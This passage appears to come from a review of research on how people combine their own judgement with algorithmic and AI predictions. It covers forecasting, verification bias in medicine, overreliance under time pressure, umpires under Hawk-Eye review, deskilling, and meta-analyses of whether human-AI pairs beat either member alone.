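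Suppose a shop manager has to forecast sales. In an ordinary week, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 units, while the manager is too optimistic and predicts 120. In another week, she knows that a promotion will add 60 units, so she predicts 180. The algorithm doesn't account for promotions and still predicts 100. The shop sells 160. If she always averages the two predictions, her forecast is 110 in the ordinary week, which is 10 too high, and 140 in the promotion week, which is 20 too low. Averaging gives the algorithm too little weight in the ordinary week and too much in the week when she knows about the promotion.

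A different constant weight wouldn't solve the problem. If she gave her own forecast three quarters of the weight, she would be exactly right in the promotion week but 15 units too high in every ordinary week. She should start from 100 and add 60 when there is a promotion. Even a manager with the right average level of reliance would have what Guo and colleagues call a discrimination loss.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong ran three online experiments. In the first, participants predicted the demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They showed the expected habit, which increased their prediction error by an estimated 20 to 61 percent. In the second, telling participants which product features the algorithm took into account, without explaining how it used them, reduced the error by 25 percent. In the third, steering participants away from averaging altogether and towards using only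 their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction reduced the error by 34 percent.

The last approach changes the question from "How much do you think we will sell?" to "How much will the promotion add?" The manager's general optimism then can't affect the forecast. This may also help explain why the merchants who adjusted their algorithm's inputs did better than those who overruled its recommendations.

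People who know what information an algorithm uses can still combine its predictions badly with their own. The radiologists did so even though they knew that CheXpert used only the X-ray. A manager can add a promotion to a forecast because it is a separate fact, but a radiologist who has formed an overall impression from the image and the history together can't easily say which part of it the AI is missing.

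### Aversion and appreciation

Older research asked whether people like or dislike taking advice from algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In a later study, they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

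In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite. In six experiments, lay people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different situations. The participants in the 2015 study had watched the algorithm err, and many of them were choosing between its forecasts and their own. Logg, Minson and Moore mostly compared an algorithm with another person as the source of advice. When people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm was weaker. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

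The fact-checking experiment suggests that the reason is overconfidence. People who think too highly of their own judgement will underuse an algorithm even if they have nothing against algorithms, and they will underuse other people's advice too. Aversion should therefore be most common among experts and in tasks where people already have an opinion. The radiologists fit this pattern. They gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, although few of them thought it inaccurate.

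Both terms describe how much people rely on algorithms overall. They are less useful for explaining results like those of Bansal and colleagues, where people relied on the AI a little too much but lost most of their accuracy by following it in the wrong cases.

### Why a person may never learn whether the machine is better

People don't always see how an algorithm's recommendations turn out, which can make it harder for them to correct their opinion of it. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient had cancer, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

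*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses what such a doctor comes to believe. She doesn't know whether a machine is better or worse than she is at recognising patients who need a biopsy. When they disagree, she follows the machine if she thinks it is probably better and her own judgement if she thinks it is probably worse. After each biopsy she checks whether the machine was right and revises her opinion of it. When there is no biopsy she learns nothing about the machine, which the paper calls verification bias.

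Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and that a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is at least 10 percent. The doctor's own judgement is right for 80 percent of patients, whether or not they have cancer. The machine, if it is the better kind, is right for 90 percent. If it is the worse kind, it recognises only 60 percent of cancers and wrongly recommends a biopsy for 30 percent of healthy patients. It is in fact the better kind. What she sees depends on whose judgement she follows:

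| The doctor follows | Biopsies | Machine was right | Machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Her own judgement | 260 | 234 | 26 |

When she follows the machine, she biopsies only the patients it selects: 90 of the 100 with cancer and 90 of the 900 without. The machine also correctly clears 810 healthy patients, but she never verifies this. Each needless biopsy is strong evidence against the machine, because the worse kind would cause three times as many. Each cancer found is weaker evidence in its favor, because the better kind finds only one and a half times as many as the worse kind. So her opinion of the machine falls, even though it is the better kind.

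Eventually she goes back to her own judgement and chooses for herself which patients to biopsy. In these patients she can check the machine's negative predictions as well as its positive ones, and it turns out to be right 90 percent of the time. Her opinion of it rises until she starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle repeats forever if the condition is rare enough, which by their formula means a prevalence below about 23 percent in this example. She has no prejudice against machines, though a colleague who watched her overrule a superior machine year after year might call it algorithm aversion.

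If the condition is common, she can make the opposite mistake. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients have a condition that only an operation can confirm, that the operation is worthwhile when the chance of the condition is at least 75 percent, and that the machine is now the worse kind. If she follows it, she operates on 420 patients who have the condition and 90 who don't. Most of these operations find the condition, as the machine predicted, and she never learns that it missed 280 other patients. She may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is. This depends partly on chance, because an early run of bad results could make her return to her own judgement, which would let her see the machine's faults.

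Mistrust affects the two mistakes differently. De Véricourt and Gurkan model it by having the doctor give too much weight to the machine's errors. If she overweights them enough, she is certain to recognize a worse machine, even when the condition is common. But she may also become permanently convinced that a better machine is worse, instead of repeatedly changing her mind.

The doctor fails to learn which kind of machine she has only if she both lacks some outcomes and ignores what she could infer from the cases she didn't verify. In the cancer example, the better machine recommends 180 biopsies per 1,000 patients and the worse kind would recommend 330, so she could tell them apart by counting recommendations. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who makes full use of the unverified cases always learns eventually which kind she has. By their formulas, the doctor in this example would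 learn it if she gave those cases a little over a third of their proper weight.

The result is mathematical, and experiments would be needed to show how far real doctors ignore unverified cases. Counting the machine's recommendations also requires the doctor to know in advance how often a good machine and a bad one would make a positive recommendation, which few users do. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she will also learn the truth about the machine if she sees the outcome of every case, whatever she decides. A hospital could come closer to that by checking later which patients who had no biopsy turned out to have cancer.

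## Whether predictions free attention or displace it

When an algorithm reads the marker for the doctor, she can spend the time she saves asking patients about their routines, or she can treat each patient with a favourable marker and move on to the next. Rational inattention allows both responses, so only experiments can show which is more common. Researchers can't observe attention directly, so most have measured time spent, mouse clicks or reaction times.

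Some evidence suggests that people redirect their attention. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some child protection teams saw an algorithm's risk score while deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. An analysis of the teams' discussion notes suggests that the score helped workers concentrate on other details of the report. But the notes record what people talked about, which is only a rough guide to how much attention they paid.

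### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua examines the opposite possibility, that people stop investigating once an algorithm is good enough. His model resembles the one with investigation limits, except that the person either spends a fixed amount of effort and learns the right answer for certain, or does not investigate at all.

Suppose the odds are even, a right decision is worth 1 and an investigation takes effort worth 0.2. If the algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, following it yields 0.75 and investigating yields 0.8 after subtracting the effort, so she investigates every case and is always right. If the algorithm is right 85 percent of the time, following it yields 0.85, so she stops investigating and is wrong in 15 percent of cases. Her net payoff rises, but her decisions get worse. This loss, like the one with tests that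 come in whole units, arises because she can't investigate just a little. It could happen to a recruiter who either reads a résumé properly or doesn't read it at all.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for his experiment through a freelancing platform, paying their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he could tell which decisions were correct.

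He randomly assigned each recruiter either no algorithm or one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted. They had to click on each section of an application to read it, so the website could record their clicks as well as the time they spent.

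Recruiters with the 75 percent algorithm spent more time on each application and clicked more than any other group, including the one without an algorithm. They were also more accurate than recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm, who followed its recommendations more often. This difference in accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that took recruiters' confidence into account, but weaker in a count of right and wrong decisions.

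Both imperfect algorithms made recruiters more accurate on average than they were with no algorithm. In a popular book quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), Ethan Mollick wrongly reports that recruiters in the experiment made worse decisions with a high-quality AI than with no AI at all.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better results from a less accurate algorithm, but his experiment supports this only in limited circumstances. Recruiters with the perfect algorithm did best, and they spent less time per application than those without an algorithm. The advantage of the 75 percent algorithm came almost entirely from experienced recruiters, who did worse than less experienced ones when they had a better algorithm. Time is also an imperfect measure of attention, since recruiters in every group worked faster in the second half of the task with little effect on accuracy.

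### Queues and countdowns

How people use the time they save may depend on what else is waiting for them. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers who joined a queue at random moments. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes and chose one of eight others. They earned more if the customer liked the joke and if the customer's total wait, including time in the queue, was short. Under high load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Participants could click a button to see what an algorithm recommended from the same four ratings.

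The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that roughly 400 people took part. Participants with an algorithm were more willing to follow it when it was good and when the load was high. But *Algorithm Reliance* reports that they served customers faster than participants without one only when both conditions held, although everyone would have earned more by working faster.

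Busy participants may also have relied on the algorithm more because they knew it better. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), a working paper on the experiment, reports that the effect of load grew over time, as serving more customers gave people more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. Scarce attention therefore explains only part of their greater reliance.

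Countdown timers can also make people rely more on an algorithm. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An algorithm recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw its recommendation, with a short explanation, before they answered, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

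In the first experiment, 159 participants worked five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers on the screen. In the table, a second-best medicine counts as half right, and "bad advice accepted" is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Seconds per case, timer | Bad advice accepted, no timer | Bad advice accepted, timer |
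|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 58% | 59% | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Recommendation first | 74% | 72% | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| Own answer first | 75% | 75% | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |

People accepted slightly more bad advice when they had a timer, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also seemed to keep their hurried habits after the timers were removed, which made the comparison harder. In a second experiment, therefore, 316 other people worked either with timers throughout or without any. People who saw the recommendation first accepted significantly more bad advice if they had timers. They were still about as accurate as people who had to answer first, and they were faster. Following the algorithm was a reasonable way to save time, since the algorithm scored 70 percent and people working alone scored less than 60 percent.

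Participants in these experiments had little or no private information. The aliens' symptoms and the rules were on the screen, and the algorithm in the joke experiment used the same ratings they did. Participants therefore couldn't use the time they saved to gather information the algorithm lacked, as a doctor could. A doctor under pressure who skips a conversation with a patient may also lose more than these participants did, because she has no other way to learn about the patient's routine.

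### Do overloaded people work harder with an algorithm?

Boyacı and colleagues predict that an accurate but partial prediction can make people investigate more, and that this happens to those with the least attention to spare. No experiment appears to have tested this directly. To do so, researchers would need a prediction that settles only part of the question and private information that takes effort to obtain. They would also have to vary people's workload at random and compare their effort with and without the prediction.

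The joke experiment comes closest to a test, because Snyder and colleagues varied the load on participants. Their result runs against the extra effort the model predicts, since a good algorithm made busy people faster. But the model predicts extra effort only when the machine's prediction leaves something worth finding out, and here the algorithm had already used the ratings that participants were looking at.

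Dell'Acqua's recruiters did work harder with the 75 percent algorithm than without one, but he didn't vary their workload. Their extra effort is also hard to explain with the model. If about half the candidates deserved an interview, any useful prediction would have reduced recruiters' uncertainty, so by the entropy formula their effort should have stayed the same or fallen. Perhaps they wanted to catch the algorithm's mistakes or felt responsible for doing so, motives the model leaves out.

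People may also work harder because using an algorithm takes effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read pieces of Java code, half of them with access to Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People react more slowly to the buzz when their main task is more demanding.

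Students' reaction times were 11.2 percent longer when they had the chatbot, even excluding periods when they were typing. Afterwards, they took a quiz on each piece of code without the chatbot, and their reaction times were still 6.9 percent longer if they had used it to read the code. Yet they rated their workload the same with and without it. They understood the code no better with the chatbot, though most scores were so high that there was little room for improvement.

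The extra work probably came from asking questions, reading the answers and checking them. In the basic model, using a prediction takes no effort, so the model omits this work. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also took slightly longer with predictions than without them.

One software engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly reported working harder with AI than before, partly because someone accountable for the output has to check it line by line. The engineer also felt that being able to do more created pressure to do more. In that case, new tasks have already taken up any attention the person could have redirected.

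### Umpires under electronic review

A machine can also affect people's attention by being available to correct their mistakes, even if it predicts nothing beforehand. In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. Officials checked challenged calls against Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates the ball with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Umpires could have relaxed, since players could now get bad calls overturned.

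*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches in which players could not challenge the umpires' calls with 589 matches in which they could. Hawk-Eye had recorded both groups, so the researchers could check the umpires' original calls.

On average, umpires did not become less accurate. Their mistake rate on balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, about 8 percent, although a 2026 revision of the paper reports that this could be due to chance. But for serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, the 2024 version found that the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points, or 22.9 percent. Across all shots, the kind of mistake umpires made changed more clearly. They called 49.0 percent of balls within 20 millimetres of the line "in", up from 42.8 percent. They became 8.6 percentage points more likely to call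 a ball in when it had landed just outside the line, and 4.1 points less likely to call it out when it had landed just inside.

The rules of tennis may explain why. Players carry on when an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, but a wrong out call ends a rally that nobody can restore. If a player successfully challenges the out call, the umpire has to decide in front of the crowd whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger. The 2024 version attributes the extra mistakes on close serves to umpires' efforts to avoid this situation.

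Almog and colleagues fitted a rational inattention model to these calls. They used the matches without challenges to estimate how hard it was for umpires to see where a ball had landed, and the matches with challenges to estimate how much umpires disliked being overruled. By this estimate, wrongly calling a ball out mattered roughly twice as much to umpires once Hawk-Eye could expose the mistake.

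The 2026 revision drops this model from its main text and discusses several explanations, including embarrassment, learning and pressure from supervisors. It also adds the finding that, within matches, umpires became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye changed a call from out to in. They became more likely to call close balls out after the opposite correction, but that shift was 8.9 percentage points smaller. This difference fits the idea that umpires especially wanted to avoid stopping play by mistake.

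Nearly all the tournaments without challenges came before those with them, so something else may have changed in between. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments that appear in both groups, the shift in mistakes was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The researchers also couldn't observe effort. Before challenges began, umpires had called most of the closest balls out, so calling more of them in may have prevented some mistakes without extra attention. The steady average accuracy makes a large overall drop in attention unlikely, but it doesn't show that umpires watched the ball more closely.

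### Making people think before they follow

Some designers try to restore attention by making it harder to accept a prediction immediately. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 participants. People had to answer before they saw the recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who immediately saw a recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this mistake the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so they may be least effective for the people most inclined to follow a prediction without thinking.

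In the experiment with aliens, people who answered first under a timer took 56 seconds per case instead of 39. They accepted 42 percent of bad advice instead of 56 percent, but their accuracy was only 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In an emergency department, a doctor might do more good by spending those 17 seconds on the next patient.

People who have already committed to an answer may also ignore good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people who worked through complex decisions step by step with an AI were less accurate than a control group on tasks where the AI's advice was right.

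Such designs may also make the work more tiring, but this is hard to measure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found no significant difference in reported workload among several forcing designs for AI-assisted writing. However, it used the same kind of questionnaire as White and colleagues, and the students in that study reported no extra workload even though their reactions had slowed.

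Withholding the recommendation in some cases doesn't necessarily keep people alert either. In the second alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues randomly varied whether one group saw the recommendation first, after an initial answer or not at all in each case. Without timers, this group accepted more bad advice in the cases where the recommendation came first than people who always saw it first.

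Another approach is to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the mazes were hard, explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the answer quickly anyway. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. These results are what we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

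The approach works only if the explanation helps people see the mistake. An algorithm could show the doctor the line in the records where it found the marker, and she could check it at a glance. That would protect her against a misread marker, but she wouldn't learn anything about the patient's routine.

### Knowledge and skill after long use

In the experiments in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), AI advice made individuals more accurate. It also made their answers more alike and reduced their "unique human knowledge", which is what people know and an AI doesn't. Simulations based on the experiments suggest that groups of people with AI advice are far less effective than groups without it.

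Suppose five doctors judge a case independently and each is right 70 percent of the time. A majority vote among them is right 84 percent of the time. If they all follow the same algorithm instead, and it is right 80 percent of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the vote's accuracy falls to 80 percent because they all make the same mistakes.

The doctors in this example may still know everything they knew before. A hospital could still use what each of them knows by recording their answers before showing them the prediction. As another remedy, Fügener and colleagues suggest tailoring the AI's advice to each person, which worked well for both individuals and groups in their analysis.

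Recovery would be harder if people lost the skill itself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

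The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the decline. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the AI's markings and searched less carefully when there were none. A doctor could probably correct that habit more quickly than she could relearn a lost skill, but the detection rates don't show whether the doctors' habits or their skills had changed.

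## How often the pair beats the better of the two

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single task, so they can't show how common synergy is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 contained experiments that qualified. Many of these experiments tested several kinds of advice or measured performance in several ways, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

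These criteria exclude tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. They also exclude much of the early research on generative AI, which seldom reported how well the AI performed alone.

### Slightly worse than the stronger member

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

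| The pair compared with | g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, pairs in the experiments did much better than their weaker member but slightly worse than their stronger one, so they showed clear augmentation but no synergy.

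Results vary widely around the average. Of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in a decision task, the pair beat the better of the two in 140, or 44 percent. This count treats small and large gains alike and includes gains that may be due to chance, but it suggests that synergy is fairly common. Sampling error explains only about 2 percent of the variation between the results, so most of it comes from real differences between the experiments.

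Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured results showing synergy, but they did find signs of such a bias for augmentation, so the 0.64 may be too high. The synergy estimate of −0.23 changes little when any one paper is left out, ranging from −0.28 to −0.19.

A small part of the shortfall comes from the way the comparison works. Suppose the person, the AI and the pair are all equally good, and an experiment measures 50 people working alone. Their average will sometimes be higher than the AI's by luck, and the pair is then compared with that higher average. This would put the pair about 0.06 behind on average, which is too little to explain the whole shortfall.

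Health care seems to follow the same pattern. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together did better than either alone less often than expected.

### Why it matters who is stronger

The pair beat people by 0.46 in the 121 comparisons where people did better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 in the 249 where the AI did better alone. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose, and would have been close to zero if the two groups had been equally common.

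Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did different tasks with help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

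Another, simpler explanation is that people tend to give their own judgement most of the weight, even when the AI is more accurate, and the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a number, their errors are unrelated, and she always gives the AI's estimate a quarter of the weight. If her average squared error is 1 and the AI's is 2, the combined estimate has an error of 0.69, lower than either alone. If her error is 2 and the AI's is 1, the combined error is 1.19, which is better than hers but worse than the AI's. The best weights would give an error of 0.67 in both cases, so her fixed weighting is nearly ideal in the first case but far from it in the second.

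For yes-or-no decisions, Campagner and colleagues trace synergy to the errors that each side corrects. When the AI is stronger and the person never abandons an answer that she and the AI both gave, the pair achieves synergy if and only if she is right in more than half of the cases in which she overrules the AI. This is hard because a stronger AI is, by definition, right in most of their disagreements.

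Campagner and colleagues compared this condition with seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. In five of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | Disagreements in which clinicians kept their answer | Share of those in which they were right |
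|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Bleeding potential in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |

The pair beat the better of the two only in the last three studies. These were also the only studies in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI, though by just one point for the spinal X-rays.

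Campagner and colleagues attribute the other four results to the dominance trap, in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit this well, because clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, more often than in two of the three studies with synergy. They were quite willing to overrule the AI, but often in the wrong cases. In the knee study, clinicians were right in 44 percent of all disagreements and in 46 percent of those where they kept their answer, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing when to keep it. Clinicians chose better in the colorectal lesion study, where the figures were 58 and 79 percent.

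### Decisions and open-ended work

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared decision tasks, in which people chose an option or gave a number, with creation tasks, such as writing a text. Decision tasks had an average synergy of −0.27 and creation tasks 0.19. The second figure could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. The supplement divides the decision tasks further:

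| What the person had to produce | Comparisons | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | 132 | −0.53 |
| One of several categories | 180 | 0.11 |
| A number | 24 | −0.81 |
| An open response | 34 | 0.19 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that pairs do better on creation tasks because these tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers.

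But the difference between creation and decision tasks may have more to do with whether the person or the AI was stronger. In the creation tasks, the pair beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the better writers. In the decision tasks, the pair beat the AI alone by 0.22 and the person alone by 0.65, so the AI was usually ahead. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each characteristic of the experiments separately, so their results don't establish whether creation tasks would still have an advantage if the AI were the better writer. Language models write much better now than they did in these experiments, so the advantage may have shrunk or disappeared.

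### Whether people could learn when to trust the AI

Explanations of the AI's output made no clear difference in the meta-analysis. Average synergy was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this average combines two opposite effects. They reexamined the same 74 studies and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn.

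In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Participants learned the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback) in only 10 of the 74 studies, which supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

| g against the better of the two (95 percent interval) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
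| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative. When they had both, it tended to be positive, though the interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, people can't learn which plausible explanations to distrust.

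These results are correlational. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for each of the characteristics Vaccaro and colleagues considered, and the effects kept the same direction. This doesn't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The most favourable estimate, 0.30, is also based on only 24 comparisons.

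On the other hand, the analysis may understate what people can learn. Most studies average performance over the whole session, including early cases, before participants had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three studies with data on each case. In these, people gradually came to follow a better AI if they had informative signals about it, but not otherwise.

Berger and colleagues believe that existing research underestimates how well people and AI can work together. That is plausible for jobs in which people soon learn the right answer. In many other jobs they learn it late or never, as when a patient doesn't get a biopsy or an applicant doesn't get a loan. For those jobs, the studies without feedback may be more realistic. A chatbot that explains its answers doesn't solve this problem. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of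 human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, who co-wrote the study, points out that a chatbot can be wrong, so its answers can't replace independent feedback.

### Whether there was a right answer to find

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make the more basic objection that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person given the same information could have worked out the best decision.

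One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights, using an AI that predicts delays. In a simplified version, participants learn that the AI is right for 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of on-time flights, but not how common delays are. If 50 of 1,000 flights are late, the AI will correctly warn of 40 delays and wrongly warn about 190 flights that are on time, so a warning is right only 17 percent of the time. If 500 flights are late, a warning is right 80 percent of the time. Ignoring warnings is therefore sensible in the first case but not in the second, and a participant can't know which case she is in. If she ignores them and researchers conclude that she trusts the AI too little, they are judging her guess about how often flights are late.

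Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies from 2018 to 2021 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Twenty-five of the 39 did not pay participants according to the scoring rule used to judge them. For example, if participants receive a flat fee and the researchers count false positives and false negatives equally, a participant who tried especially hard to avoid one type of error would look worse than she was.

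When participants do have enough information, researchers can ask where they go wrong. A person may start from a mistaken idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise her belief by the wrong amount, or hold the right belief and still choose the wrong action. Each mistake needs a different remedy. Clearer graphics, for example, would help only someone who misreads the display.

The objection doesn't invalidate the averages in the meta-analysis. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether advice changed performance, even if participants lacked information. But such an experiment can't show that they used the advice badly. On average, an ideal user never does worse than the better of the two, but only because she knows how reliable each is. Many participants didn't know that, so some of the shortfall of 0.23 may be due to poor instructions rather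 than poor judgement.

Incomplete instructions are unlikely to fully explain why a pair fails to beat the better of the two. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were well informed about the AI, and its predictions still didn't make them more accurate on average. Feedback could in principle supply what the instructions leave out, but Hullman and colleagues note that people can learn only a little from each case. If one flight in 20 is delayed, a participant who sees 30 flights will probably see only one or two delays.

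### Few experiments involve private information

The doctor in the running example achieves synergy because she can ask about the patient's routine and the algorithm can't. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about people in her position because Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the type of task, data, AI and participant, among other things, but not whether people knew something the AI didn't. Berger and colleagues added opportunities to learn, but having an opportunity to learn is different from knowing something the AI doesn't.

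In most laboratory tasks, the person and the AI see the same material, such as a hotel review or a photograph of a bird. People can still contribute by interpreting it differently, as they did with the birds. A low average for such tasks is weak evidence against pairing an algorithm with someone who can find out more. But extra information does not always lead to better decisions. The bail judges saw defendants in person and still made worse choices than an algorithm that had only the written record.

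People can add a good deal even without private information. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed the stock of three products, using real sales data. In each period, a participant decided how many units to order. She earned money on each sale and paid for unsold stock. She always had a standard inventory formula's recommendation. For one product, this was her only help. For another, she also saw an order recommended by a language model, with its reasons. For the third, the language model placed the orders itself, and she could give it written guidance every four periods. The researchers assigned these arrangements to products at random.

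| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula and a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person with the formula and the language model's advice | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's advice scored about 10 percent more than the better of the person and the language model when each had only the formula. The "person alone" therefore already had an algorithm's help. This baseline is sensible because firms have used such formulas for decades, but most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected used a different one.

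The participants saw the same product descriptions, dates, sales and deliveries as the language model. They improved on its orders by reacting to sudden jumps in demand and by ordering fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. They also noticed when a shipment was never going to arrive. The formula kept counting lost shipments as stock on its way, and the language model sometimes failed to correct this. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the language model contributed the same kind of reasoning but overlooked different things.

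Participants also saw the actual demand after every period, and the language model's recommendations came with reasons. Berger and colleagues associate this combination of feedback and explanations with synergy, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether it caused the gain.

### Averages and individuals

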